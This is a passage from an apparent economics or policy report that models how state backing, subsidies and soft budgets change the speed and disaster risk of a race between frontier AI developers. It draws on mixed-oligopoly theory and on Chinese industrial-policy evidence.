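A developer's decision to continue after losses is even weaker evidence of what it wants. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which excluded $2.6 billion of employee pay in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Private investors kept paying because they expected large profits later. How backers respond to bad news matters more. As investors grew more cautious that autumn, OpenAI's new round valued it at about $1.25 trillion, below the $1.5 trillion it had first sought, and the initial closing raised $11 billion of the $30 billion it wanted. Backers who paid as much after bad news as before it would look more like a government covering losses, and that kind of support changes which projects survive.

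Training on domestic chips that perform worse seems to be the clearest sign of a state goal when the developer could lawfully buy better foreign chips at a similar price. Hoje Macau's *DeepSeek poderá valer 38 mil milhões de euros com apoio de fundo* (2026) noted that DeepSeek adapted V4 to run on Huawei's Ascend 950PR. RAND found in 2025 that Huawei's chips lagged behind Nvidia's and that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware. But Nvidia's advanced chips were still barred from China, and a company that cares only about profit would also learn to use the hardware it can reliably buy, accepting some loss now to protect itself against tighter controls. DeepSeek's reported return to Nvidia for training in 2025 is evidence against a state goal.

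The timing of a developer's conduct is more helpful than any single type of conduct. DeepSeek was selling access cheaply in 2024, released R1 with open weights in January 2025 and adapted V4 to Huawei chips by April 2026, all before it had a state shareholder. State equity cannot have caused any of this, although official pressure or the hope of future support might have contributed. Changes in DeepSeek's conduct from now on will be a better test of the effect of state equity, provided that nothing else changes at the same time. That condition is hard to meet because DeepSeek is also preparing to list its shares, and public shareholders may push it toward profit just as state investors acquire an interest in its direction.

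### Common mistakes

State funding is a poor guide to whether a government directs a developer, especially in China. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed in China's private-equity market in 2025, according to Zerone data cited in Chen (2026), *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. If public money proved public control, nearly every Chinese start-up with outside investors would count as government-controlled, and the category would no longer distinguish one developer from another. Judging by funding would also class Anthropic as free of government direction even while its models were under export controls.

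A model that treats a whole country as one player also leaves out disagreements within it. Chen describes Chinese public capital as flowing through national funds, local investment vehicles, state-owned enterprises and privately managed funds, and those bodies answer to different people. A city that wants a successful local company has no reason to slow down for the sake of a laboratory in another province. In the US, Semafor found that the Treasury secretary favoured using AI shares to fund investment accounts for Americans, while the commerce secretary preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund.

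The error changes the model's predictions. If one US developer faces two Chinese ones that also compete with each other, all with equal stakes, the risk of disaster is about 13%, as in the running example with three developers. A modeller who merged the Chinese developers into a single player would predict 10% and overlook the competition between them. Merging them is justified only if somebody in Beijing can make them share their chips and stop racing each other, which a shareholder with a few percent of each cannot do.

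## Writing state goals into the developer's objective

Once a modeller knows who directs a state-backed developer and roughly what those people want, the next step is to write those goals as a formula. Economists have done this since the 1960s for mixed oligopolies, which are markets where a few firms can affect prices and at least one of them, usually state-owned, pursues something other than profit. *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises* (Poyago-Theotoky, 2024) surveys the results. Most of them concern how much firms sell, not how fast they do research, but the same ways of writing the objective can be used in a model of a race.

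### Four ways to write the objective

From here on, developer 2 in the running example is state-backed, while developer 1 is still a private company with a stake of 100. The best-known formula comes from a study of part-privatised firms that Matsumura published in 1998. The firm maximises

θW + (1 − θ)π,

where π is its own profit, W is national welfare and θ is a weight between 0 and 1. W already includes the firm's profit, so the formula can also take the form π + θ(W − π). Profit always counts in full, and θ is the weight on the gains and losses of everybody else the state cares about.

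In a race, those other gains and losses affect speed only if they depend on who wins. Let E be how much better off everyone else the state cares about is if developer 2 wins rather than developer 1. Developer 2's effective stake is then (V + θE)/c. E can be negative, for instance when the state also cares about the rival's shareholders.

The other forms are simpler, and each changes the stake in its own way.

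| Form | What the developer adds to profit | Effective stake | Suits a state that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | θ times the net gains of everybody else | (V + θE)/c | shares control with private owners |
| Winning bonus | B if it wins | (V + B)/c | wants to be first |
| Weight on scale | s for each unit of effort | V/(c − s) | wants a large industry at home |
| Penalty | −L if a foreign rival wins | (V + L)/c | fears one particular rival |

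In Matsumura's setting, θ is the government's share of the company, which is reasonable if votes follow shares. Elsewhere, the state's shareholding is a poor measure of θ, which has to reflect who makes the decisions. The state owns at least 3.5% of DeepSeek, but officials reportedly influenced the company's choice of chips before the state owned any of it. Setting θ at 0.035 and E at 100 in the running example would raise the risk of disaster only from 10% to 10.2%, so a modeller who relied on the shareholding might underestimate the effect of state backing.

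A winning bonus suits a government that wants victory for standing or strategic advantage, whatever the product earns. Suppose developer 2's government values winning at 200, which is the commercial prize of 100 plus a bonus of 100. The stakes are then 100 and 200, and the formulas from the baseline give:

| | Both private | Developer 2 values winning at 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1's effort | 25 | 22.2 |
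| Developer 2's effort | 25 | 44.4 |
| Total effort | 50 | 66.7 |
| Developer 2's chance of winning | 50% | 67% |
| Risk of disaster | 10% | 13.3% |

The private developer slows down a little, because extra effort gains it less when its rival is far ahead, but the state-backed developer speeds up by much more. The private developer's expected profit falls from 25 to 11.1. The state-backed developer's expected commercial profit also falls, from 25 to 22.2, but its government accepts this for better odds of winning. Total effort is the same as in a race among three private developers, so doubling one developer's stake raises the risk as much as adding a third company.

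A penalty of 100 for a foreign victory produces exactly the same efforts. With two developers, one loses whenever the other wins, so avoiding a loss of 100 is worth as much as gaining a bonus of 100. The two forms separate once a second domestic developer joins the race. Under a bonus for its own victory, developer 2 values a win taken from its compatriot at 200. Under a penalty it values that win at only 100, because the state would have escaped the foreign victory either way. (The enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues is a penalty of this kind, except that every team feels it toward every other.)

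Some governments may value scale itself, such as the number of data centres built or engineers employed at home. If each unit of effort is worth s to the government, its net cost to the developer is c − s. With c = 1 and s = 0.5, the stake is 100/0.5 = 200, and developer 2 again spends 44.4. A modeller can distinguish this motive from a winning bonus by how spending responds to a change in the commercial prize. If the prize falls from 100 to 50 for both developers, a developer with a bonus of 100 has a stake of 150 and spends 28.1, while one that values scale has a stake of 100 and spends 22.2. The value of s must also stay below 1, because at s = 1 effort has no net cost to the developer and the model puts no limit on effort.

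Market share and adoption are harder to classify. If only the winner gains users, a weight on market share works like a bonus for winning. But if domestic factories and hospitals can run a capable open model whoever wins, the benefit of adoption doesn't depend on winning and is not part of the stake. In the dispute over China's aims, E is therefore large if the frontier reading is right and may be close to zero if the adoption reading is right.

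### When an order to a manager changes the rival's behaviour

A developer's objective can differ from its owner's. *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (Vickers, 1985) and *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) showed that an owner who wants only profit can sometimes earn more by telling a manager to pursue something else. Economists call this strategic delegation.

Two firms have unit costs of 10 and sell in a market where the price is 100 minus total output. If both maximise profit, each sells 30 units and earns 900. If the first owner instead tells its manager to treat every unit sold as worth an extra 22.5, the manager sells 45. The second firm, facing a lower price, cuts its sales to 22.5. Because of that cut, the first firm's profit rises to about 1,013, while its rival's falls to 506. When both owners try this, each ends up adding 18 per unit, and each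 firm sells 36 units and earns only 648. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete by setting prices, owners instead want managers to hold back on sales, because a higher price encourages the rival to raise its own.

In the running example, the value of such an order depends on which side is the favourite. An owner whose true stake is 100, the same as its rival's, gains nothing by exaggerating it. If its manager acts as though winning were worth 200, its expected profit drops from 25 to 22.2. An owner with a smaller stake than its rival would gain by ordering restraint, since the rival would then spend less too. But a government that truly values winning at 200 is already the favourite. If it orders its developer (developer 2) to act as though winning were worth 400, that developer spends 64 and the private rival cuts its spending to 16. The government's expected payoff, by its own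 valuation, rises from 88.9 to 96, and the risk of disaster rises to 16%.

The order helps the government only if the rival knows about it. Otherwise the rival keeps spending 22.2, and developer 2 responds by spending 72. The government's payoff is then 80.8, less than if it had given no order.

The order also has to be hard to reverse. Once the rival has cut back to 16, the government would do best to let developer 2 ease off to 40.6, which would raise its payoff to 102.9. A rival that expects this has no reason to cut back. So a rival may hear a minister's speech about winning the race and not believe it. Money that a government has already committed for several years is better evidence. *Stochastic control model for R&D race in a mixed duopoly with spillovers* (Wang, Leung and Kwok, 2015) goes further. It fixes the public side's research effort at the start, on the ground that governments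 usually plan research budgets in advance, and lets only the private firm respond.

In a mixed oligopoly, a government that cares about welfare may do better by delegating to a firm that cares partly about profit. In Matsumura's model of one public and one private firm, complete privatisation is never the best policy, and complete nationalisation is best only if the public firm is a monopoly. A public firm that maximises welfare alone expands until the price just covers the cost of its last unit, which takes business from the private firm even where the private firm could have produced more cheaply. If the public firm also gives some weight to profit, it sells less and the private firm sells more. Barros reached a similar conclusion in 1994 about the incentives governments give public managers.

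Governments may also assign an objective for appearance's sake. Poyago-Theotoky describes a model by White (2002) in which delegation lets a government pursue an unpopular programme while hiding its real political preferences. A state laboratory's published mission statement is therefore evidence of what the government wants others to believe, and only indirect evidence of its actual goals.

### Races between a public and a private firm

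The best-known real race of this kind was between the publicly funded Human Genome Project and the company Celera Genomics to sequence the human genome. *Regulating Innovative Activity* (Delbono and Denicolò, 1991; published as a journal article in 1993) had already modelled the effect of a public competitor on such a race. It starts from the problem that private firms in a winner-take-all race duplicate each other's research, and replaces one of two private firms with a public firm that maximises welfare. Both firms then invest less than two private firms would, and the innovation arrives later, but society is better off.

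Naseem (2002), in *Essays on Mixed Oligopoly and Agricultural R&D*, models a research race between two firms, one of them public. As in Lee and Wilde's race, the firms pay for research until one succeeds, with diminishing returns to extra spending. Society gains the same amount whichever firm succeeds. The public firm's payoff is the expected value of that gain minus both firms' research costs.

A private firm adds effort to bring the innovation forward, to end its own running costs sooner, and for a better chance of taking the prize from the other firm. The public firm also wants the innovation sooner, and it wants to end both firms' running costs, but it gains nothing by taking the prize from another firm. Taking the prize is the larger motive, so the public firm spends less. The private firm then spends slightly less too, because a slower rival is less of a threat.

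The size of the effect depends on the parameter values. In his illustrations, Naseem uses an innovation worth 100 a year, a discount rate of 10%, and a success rate of x/(1 + x) for a firm that spends x. Solving his equations with those values gives the following results.

| | First private firm | Second firm | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two private firms | 22.1 | 22.1 | 44.3 |
| One private, one public | 21.7 | 7.2 | 28.9 |
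| Best joint plan | 6.8 | 6.8 | 13.7 |

Replacing a private firm with a public one cuts research spending by about a third but lengthens the expected wait for the innovation by only about 4%, so most of the spending it removes was duplication. The change brings about half the welfare gain of the best joint plan. Nearly all the saving comes from the public firm spending less, as the private firm barely changes its behaviour.

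*R&D competition between public and private sectors* (Ishibashi and Matsumura, 2006) seems to reach the opposite result. In its patent race, the public side spends more on research than is best for social welfare, according to the summary in *Cournot vs. Bertrand in mixed markets with R&D* (Basak and Wang, 2019). Two differences explain most of the apparent conflict.

One difference between the models is what the competitors choose. In the race of Delbono and Denicolò, the innovation has a fixed size and the firms decide only how hard to pursue it. In Ishibashi and Matsumura's model, a public research institute and a private firm also choose how large an innovation to aim for. According to Poyago-Theotoky, the institute aims for too small an innovation and spends too much on it. An AI laboratory makes a similar choice when it decides whether to release a modest improvement soon or work longer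 on a larger one, so a model with a single fixed prize could miss this kind of waste.

The other difference is the standard of comparison. Delbono and Denicolò compare the public firm with the private one it replaces, while Ishibashi and Matsumura measure overspending against the best outcome for society. Both findings can be true of the same firm. In the table above, the public firm spends far less than a private firm would, but its 7.2 is still more than the 6.8 it would spend under the best joint plan. Wang and colleagues therefore read Ishibashi and Matsumura as confirming that the public sector reduces wasteful research spending, but also showing that the government needs further controls to reach the best outcome.

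Strategic delegation suggests why further controls help. A public firm that maximises welfare takes the private firm's effort as given. But in Delbono and Denicolò's race model, the private firm already spends too much, and it would spend less if the public firm did. A government that could fix the public firm's effort in advance would therefore set it slightly below the level the firm would choose itself.

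### Why a foreign rival changes the result

In both papers, the innovation is worth the same to society whoever makes it. That assumption is reasonable for a university laboratory and a company in the same country, but it fits poorly in a race where the state counts only benefits to its own citizens and the other developer is foreign.

In Naseem's version of the model, suppose the state values the innovation only if its own firm makes it, and ignores the foreign firm's research costs. The public firm's payoff is then the prize multiplied by its own chance of winning, minus its own costs, which is the same as the private firm's payoff. Both firms go back to spending 22.1, and the savings from the public firm's restraint disappear, although it still maximises welfare as its government defines it.

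In the running example, too, a state that gives the same weight to welfare can slow the race or speed it up. Suppose θ is 0.5. In the first case, the rival is domestic and the state counts its profits too. The rival loses 100 if developer 2 wins, so E is −100 and the stake is 50. Developer 2 spends 11.1, developer 1 spends 22.2, and the risk falls to 6.7%. In the second case, the rival is foreign, and a home victory brings the country's citizens 100 beyond the developer's profit, so E is +100 and the stake is 150. Developer 2 then spends 36, developer 1 spends 24, and the risk rises to 12%.

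Leaving out the foreigners accounts for only part of this difference. It raises E from −100 to zero, so developer 2 makes the same effort as an ordinary private company. Developer 2 will go faster than that only if the state expects a home victory to give its citizens something the developer cannot sell, such as military security or a domestic supplier that no foreign government can cut off.

Citizens may also benefit when a foreign developer wins, because they can buy its products. *Endogenous Timing in a Mixed Duopoly* (De Feo, 2014) models a public firm that competes on output with a private firm, domestic or foreign. The public firm's objective rises when its rival produces more, whereas a private firm's objective falls. If the same were true of AI, a state that cared only about its own citizens might have a small or even negative E against a foreign developer with a better and cheaper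 product. This depends on the product remaining available. The US export controls on Anthropic's models gave other governments a reason to expect less benefit from an American victory, and so to place more value on winning themselves.

National objectives do not automatically restrain public firms in ordinary trade either. In 1994, Corneo and Jeanne modelled an integrated market in which each public firm counts only its own country's surplus, and found that countries with a public firm become net exporters. Their model has no research race, so it does not show how fast such firms would innovate, but it is a reason not to assume that a public firm will hold back merely because it maximises welfare.

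### Weights that assume the conclusion

The typical error in models of this kind is to choose weights that determine the conclusion in advance. In the running example, total effort rises whenever w2 rises. So a modeller who gives the state a winning bonus of 100 and concludes that state backing makes the race faster and more dangerous has only restated that assumption. A modeller who assumed a public firm of the Delbono and Denicolò type could just as easily conclude the opposite.

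In mixed oligopoly theory, if public and private firms make the same product at the same constant unit cost, a public firm that maximises welfare sells at cost and supplies the whole market, and the private firms produce nothing. This well-known result depends on the cost assumption and reveals little about real industries. Economists get more plausible results by letting unit costs rise with output or differ between the firms.

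The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of weight. In 1994 Nett modelled a public firm that maximises output subject to breaking even. Its private competitor invests more in cutting production costs, because low costs are the best defence against an aggressive seller. In 2008 Bárcena-Ruiz extended the model to a public firm that maximises a weighted sum of consumers' and producers' surplus, and found that the public firm can then be more innovative than the private one. Basak and Wang also find that the public firm invests more, in a model where each firm's research lowers its own costs and there is no race for a prize. A claim that state-backed firms are more or less innovative should hold under different formulas before anybody relies on it.

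The simplest test is to vary the weights and see whether the conclusion changes. The table gives the risk of disaster in the running example for different values of θ and E. When both developers are private, the risk is 10%.

| E, what others gain if developer 2 wins | θ = 0.25 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 8.6% | 6.7% | near 0% |
| −50 | 9.3% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
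| +100 | 11.1% | 12% | 13.3% |
| +300 | 12.7% | 14.3% | 16% |

The sign of E determines whether the risk rises or falls from 10%, and the weight θ determines how far it moves. Estimating E therefore deserves more effort than estimating θ from shareholdings. The result is most useful when reported as a threshold. State backing speeds up this race if the people whom the state counts gain more from a home victory than from a foreign one, not counting what the developer itself earns. Readers can then use their own evidence to judge, and disagree about, whether this condition holds for a particular government.

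Weights inferred from conduct need a separate check. Putting the stake of 150 from the previous section back into the formulas only checks the arithmetic, because it returns the efforts from which the stake was derived. The modeller can test the inferred stake when conditions change, for example when the commercial prize shrinks or a new competitor enters, by predicting the developer's response before seeing it.

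Some conclusions hold for every choice of weights but still depend on another assumption. In the example, total effort stays below 100 and the risk below 20% however large E becomes, because the private developer withdraws as the state-backed one speeds up. These limits result from the rule that a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. Varying the weights alone will not reveal that dependence, so the modeller has to change the rule as well.

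## Adding subsidies: cheaper effort and budgets that do not bind

A government can make its developer go faster without changing what the developer wants. It can pay some of the bills, buy shares, promise to purchase the finished product, or keep the developer in business after a failure. People tend to call all of these subsidies, but each changes a different part of a race model, and some may not affect speed.

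### Where each kind of support enters

Cheap compute and cheap electricity lower c, the developer's cost for one unit of speed effort, so the developer buys more of it.

Equity does not change c. It gives the developer more money to spend, which matters only if the developer was short of money. Suppose that developer 2 in the running example can raise no more than 10. Developer 1 then spends 21.6, and the risk of disaster is 6.3%. If a state fund puts in another 15, both developers spend 25 and the risk rises to the baseline 10%. Further capital changes nothing, because a profit-seeking developer has no reason to spend it on speed. The national AI fund provided 2% of DeepSeek's first round, alongside plenty of private money, so it probably had little direct effect of this kind.

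The memory-chip maker CXMT is closer to the case of a company short of money. The city of Hefei first took a stake in CXMT in 2016, when the company had no products or customers, according to City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash* (2026). Ten years later, CXMT raised $8.6 billion on the Shanghai stock market. One success chosen in hindsight doesn't show that such investments usually pay off, and the same commentary acknowledges that state funds can misprice risk and sustain businesses that should fail.

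Procurement raises the prize, V, if only the winner gets the order. A government order worth 50 that is open only to developer 2, and only if it wins, raises developer 2's stake to 150 and the risk to 12%. If the government buys from its own developer regardless of who wins, the order does not add to the stake and works like equity.

Governments can also subsidise a developer's customers, but the developer may end up with the money. In the model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a developer sometimes charges a low fee so that a business customer gains experience with its models and stays when a competitor arrives. A subsidy for using the model can make it more profitable to charge a high fee and keep the customer by publishing less, which makes switching harder. The fee may rise by more than the subsidy, so the customer pays more than before and invests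 less in adapting the model. Under other conditions, a small subsidy benefits the developers, the customer and the public. Modellers therefore need to check how much of an adoption subsidy ends up in the developer's prize.

### Half the cost or twice the prize

Suppose the government instead pays half of developer 2's costs, so that c falls from 1 to 0.5. Developer 2's effective stake, V/c, then rises from 100 to 200, as it did when the government valued winning at 200.

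| Developer 2's position | Developer 1's effort | Developer 2's effort | Total effort | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state backing | 25 | 25 | 50 | 10% |
| Government pays half its costs | 22.2 | 44.4 | 66.7 | 13.3% |
| Winning is worth 200 to it | 22.2 | 44.4 | 66.7 | 13.3% |
| Both | 16 | 64 | 80 | 16% |

From the efforts of 22.2 and 44.4, a modeller can infer only the effective stake, not whether the government subsidises effort or places extra value on winning. The developer's accounts would help to distinguish the two. A subsidised profit-seeker expects a profit of 44.4 while its government pays 22.2, whereas an unsubsidised developer that values winning at 200 pays for everything itself and expects a commercial profit of only 22.2. If the accounts leave out help in kind, the modeller can again look at how effort changes with the commercial prize.

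With both the subsidy and the state goal, the stake is 400. Developer 2 wins four times out of five, and the subsidy costs the government 32. The second doubling of the stake adds less risk than the first, because the private developer cuts its effort further.

### Paying first to make a rival retreat

A government may subsidise research even if it cares only about national income. *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (Spencer and Brander, 1983) gives the classic explanation, using a model of a three-stage contest. Governments announce their subsidies, then a home firm and a foreign firm choose how much research to do, and then how much to sell abroad. Research lowers production costs, so a firm that does more research sells more.

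The order of moves matters because each firm looks ahead. If the home government pays part of the home firm's research bill, the foreign firm expects its competitor to have lower costs and be more aggressive. It therefore expects to sell less, which makes its own research less worthwhile, so it does less of it. The home firm could not achieve this by announcing a large research programme without a subsidy, because the foreign firm would know that the programme would be profitable only with one.

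A numerical example with invented figures uses the market from the delegation example, where the price is 100 minus total output. Both firms start with a unit cost of 25. Cutting that cost by 15 takes 300 of research spending, and the spending needed rises with the square of the cut. A country's gain is its firm's profit minus the subsidy.

| | Home firm's cost cut | Foreign firm's cost cut | Home country's gain | Foreign country's gain |
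|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidies | 15 | 15 | 600 | 600 |
| Home government pays 11% of research | 18.2 | 14.2 | 608 | 537 |
| Each government pays 14% | 17.9 | 17.9 | 531 | 531 |

If the foreign government offers no subsidy, the home government does best with a rate of 11%. The home country gains 8 and the other country loses 63. If both governments can subsidise, each does best to pay about 14% when the other does the same, and both countries end up worse off than with no subsidies. Spencer and Brander concluded more generally that a subsidy can benefit the country that grants it, but that subsidising against each other is jointly bad for the countries involved. Buyers gain because they get more output at a lower price, but in this example they live in neither country.

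The argument works only if the rival does less research when the home firm does more. In the running example, an evenly matched rival does not cut its research. Paying half of developer 2's costs has the same effect on efforts and payoffs as ordering it to act as though winning were worth twice as much. The subsidy therefore leaves a government that values winning at 100 worse off, but benefits one that values it at 200, whose developer is already the favourite. If two governments that value winning at 100 each paid half of their own developer's costs, each government and its developer would together spend 50 for an even chance of a commercial prize of 100. The risk of disaster, which trade models leave out, would be 20%.

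Firms can also undo the strategy by cooperating. *Research Joint Ventures, Licensing, and Industrial Policy* models firms that can pool their research and license their innovations to each other, and finds that they do so in a way that removes the strategic benefit of research. Companies divided by export controls could hardly sign such agreements, so this objection is probably weaker for a race between the United States and China than for one between allies.

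### Projects that nobody stops

So far we have assumed that the government keeps to a stated subsidy. The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied what happens when it cannot. State firms in socialist economies rarely went bankrupt, and their managers knew it. According to Maskin and Xu's *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (2001), Kornai identified two features of a soft budget constraint: the authorities renegotiate a firm's finances after the event, and they have a close administrative relationship with the firm.

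Dewatripont and Maskin offered an explanation in 1995 that does not assume officials are foolish or corrupt. Some projects take one period and others take two, each period costs 1, and only the person proposing a project knows which kind it is. Suppose a slow project eventually returns 1.5, net of supervision costs. A financier who knew at the start that a project was slow would reject it, because it costs 2 in total. But the financier finds out only after spending the first unit, and by then spending a second returns 1.5, while stopping returns nothing. So the financier pays again. People with slow projects foresee this and apply for money, since they benefit personally from finishing.

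When financiers are small and numerous, the one that first funded a project may not have the money to fund it again. A second financier would want a share of the return, which gives the first less reason to supervise the project carefully. The expected return might then fall from 1.5 to 0.9, and nobody will pay another unit for that. People with slow projects therefore expect no rescue and do not apply.

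A government that also values jobs or the standing of a national champion gains more from finishing a project than a bank would, so it has more reason to continue. Maskin and Xu also describe a model by Li (1992) in which public ownership gives the manager, who always wants to continue, a say in refinancing.

Innovation adds a difficulty, because even the innovator does not know at the outset whether a project is good. In Qian and Xu's version, a project goes through research, then development, and a bad one needs further development at the end. For example, if these stages cost 2, 3 and 4, and a finished project is worth 6 on average, a good project costs 5 and is worth doing. A bad one costs 9 and is not, but once 5 has been spent, spending another 4 still produces something worth 6. The innovator learns whether the project is good after the research stage. If rescue is impossible, an innovator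 with a bad project stops there, having lost 2. If rescue is certain, the innovator keeps quiet and continues, and the project loses 3. Qian and Xu (1992) call this consequence "too-late-to stop" in *Innovation and financial constraints centralised and decentralised economies*.

A government that knows it will be unable to stop bad projects has good reason to be cautious about starting any, so it sends proposals to committees and experts first. *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (Qian and Xu, 1998) concludes that this screening delays innovation and rejects promising projects. Soft budgets can therefore slow innovation as well as prolong failures. The damage should be greatest where experts know least in advance. Maskin and Xu contrast Soviet aerospace, whose physics was well understood from the beginning, with Soviet computing, where the science was new and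 central screening worked badly. Frontier AI looks more like early computing in this respect, though spending large sums on a method that already works may be easier to assess in advance than inventing a new one.

The expectation of rescue has two further effects in a race. First, it makes losing less expensive. If the government promises to refund all of developer 2's spending whenever developer 2 loses, developer 2 spends 30.8, developer 1 spends 24.7, and the risk rises from 10% to 11.1%. Second, rescue can keep an extra developer in the race. Suppose that staying in costs each developer 15, whatever its speed. With two developers, each expects 25 before this charge, so both stay. With three, each would expect about 11, so one would leave. If the government covers that developer's losses, all three stay and the risk is about 13%.

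It is hard to tell from theory whether China's system has this weakness. State money dominates its venture capital, but many separate funds and local governments control that money. Maskin and Xu report arguments that local governments were less able or less willing to rescue failing firms because they had limited means and competed for outside investment. Those arguments apply better to a start-up backed by one city than to a laboratory that several ministries and state companies want to survive.

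### When cheaper compute makes AI safer, and when it does not

In the running example a subsidy always raises the risk, because a developer can only spend on speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers spend on safety too. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, p, and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The odds that it avoids causing a disaster are

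s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ), with p = B · Xp^β,

where Xs and Xp are the compute for safety and for performance. The exponents α and β measure how quickly each improves with more compute. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. A disaster costs every developer something and cancels the prize.

If compute gets cheaper for everyone, identical developers buy more for both safety and performance. More safety compute raises the odds of avoiding disaster, while more performance lowers them when θ is positive. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β and increases it if θ is smaller. With α and β both at 0.5, the threshold is 1. Doubling both kinds of compute then multiplies the odds of safety by 1.19 if θ is 0.5, but by 0.84 if θ is 1.5. Nobody has a good estimate of θ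 for frontier systems, so we can't yet use this condition to determine whether cheaper compute would make them safer.

A subsidy for one developer has a less regular effect. Unless θ is low, a modest discount makes a disaster more likely, for the same reason as a general price cut. As the discount grows, the other developer becomes unable to compete, the favoured one can both win and be careful, and the probability of disaster falls to zero in the limit. In the running example, by contrast, the risk climbs toward its 20% ceiling as developer 2's costs approach zero, because that developer never turns its resources to safety.

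The better limit to use as a guide depends on what the subsidised developer wants. Jensen and colleagues note that their result fails if developers value performance for its own sake, for example because they want advanced AI sooner even without a competitor. A profit-seeking developer far in the lead might well relax and test its systems, but a state laboratory has less reason to if it has orders to build the most capable system possible or to meet a date in a national plan.

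The effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. Suppose one developer gets twice as much performance from the same compute. When greater capability makes safety much harder to achieve (high θ), a half-price subsidy does less harm if it goes to the stronger developer, which can then ease off. Giving it to the weaker one narrows the gap and makes both cut corners on safety. At the highest values of θ, giving no subsidy is better than subsidizing either developer. When θ is low, and each developer can cause a disaster whether or not it wins, the weaker developer is the better recipient.

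In the model, subsidising the more cautious developer is not always safer. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer wrongly believes that safety is trivially easy, the subsidy should go to its competitor. If their beliefs differ only somewhat, the subsidy may be better spent on the careless one. The same can happen when developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. Subsidising the cautious developer puts pressure on the careless one, which then cuts safety sharply. Subsidising the careless one removes that pressure, and the cautious developer gives up relatively little safety to keep pace.

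Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many combinations of parameter values and checked that each pattern held, but they did not prove the patterns. The model also assumes that no developer enters or leaves the race, so it cannot describe a state rescuing one that would otherwise drop out.

### What Chinese subsidies have bought

Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, give the most complete accounting of a Chinese industrial subsidy, the support that China gave its shipyards from 2006. Nobody publishes the amounts, so they estimated them from how shipyards' costs and decisions changed when the policy began. They put the total to 2013 at 624 billion yuan ($91 billion). They then simulated the world shipbuilding industry with and without each kind of support.

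As officials had wanted, the subsidies raised China's share of the world market by 42%, and China became the largest producer. But 70% of the additional Chinese output replaced ships that Japan and South Korea would have built, and yards there lost 144 billion yuan in profit. Spencer and Brander's argument requires rivals to retreat in this way, but it also requires a net gain for the subsidising country, and the industry's profits do not show one. Over the long run, each yuan of subsidy raised the profits of Chinese yards by only 0.18 yuan. Barwick and colleagues think strategic profit-shifting explains little here, because the world has too many shipbuilders for any of them to earn much above cost. Frontier AI has far fewer competitors, so the argument might fit it better.

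The form of support made a large difference. For each type of subsidy, the table shows how much one yuan added to the industry's profits when the simulation included only that type.

| Support | Examples | Added profit per yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Cheap long-term loans, tax relief | 0.74 |
| Production | Cheap steel, export credit | 0.50 |
| Entry | Land below the market price | 0.32 |
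| All together | | 0.18 |

Entry subsidies made up more than two thirds of the spending. They drew in small, inefficient yards, and 143 firms entered, compared with 64 that would have entered without support. The production and investment subsidies helped some of these yards survive. In race terms, the government was adding competitors as well as making effort cheaper, and the two policies together did worse than either alone.

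The evidence for soft budgets is mixed. By 2013, 38 firms had left the industry, only slightly fewer than the 43 that left in the simulation without subsidies. The number of active yards later fell by almost half from its 2009 peak. After the financial crisis the government stopped new entry and favoured a "White List" of approved firms. Supporting only the 56 most profitable yards would have returned 0.71 yuan per yuan, against 0.37 for supporting everyone. Officials included only 31 of those yards in their own list of 56, which leaned toward state-owned firms.

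Profit may also be the wrong test. Barwick and colleagues estimate that cheaper shipping raised China's trade by about $144 billion a year, on subsidies averaging $11.3 billion, although the value of extra trade is not the same as a welfare gain. They also found suggestive signs that naval shipbuilding benefited. But shipbuilding differs from AI in ways that matter for a race, because the technology was mature, yards' costs did not fall with experience, and there was no special prize for finishing first.

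*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces $184 billion from Chinese government venture funds to 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. At the time of investment, the firms that private funds chose had produced about three times as much software as those the government chose. But the government-backed firms then grew faster, increasing their software output by around 500% by the end of 2023. The government invested first in 71% of the firms that had both kinds of investor. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the firm itself than when the government's money had arrived through another fund, which suggests that they valued the government's choice as well as its money.

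This is better than the shipbuilding record would suggest, but it does not show that the subsidies worked. A firm with little software can grow quickly in percentage terms, and the privately backed firms still produced more in total. Government funds may have picked firms that would have grown anyway. Investors who followed may have been attracted by a firm's promise, its official connections, or the fact that officials seemed unlikely to let it fail. Beraja and colleagues say that more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the spending. They also identified AI firms by words such as "automation" and "big data" in company registrations, so their results mostly concern ordinary software businesses rather than frontier developers.

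By 2026 the worry was that there was more state money than good companies to invest in. Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (2026), reports that state capital supplied 82% of new commitments to Chinese venture funds in 2024, after foreign investors withdrew and regulation constrained private ones. Valuations then rose faster than revenues, and about 80,000 AI companies dissolved or deregistered within two years. Many Chinese investors see a bubble, but Wang thinks it more likely that industrial policy is working as intended, since Beijing built up its solar panel and electric vehicle industries by financing far more companies than could survive.

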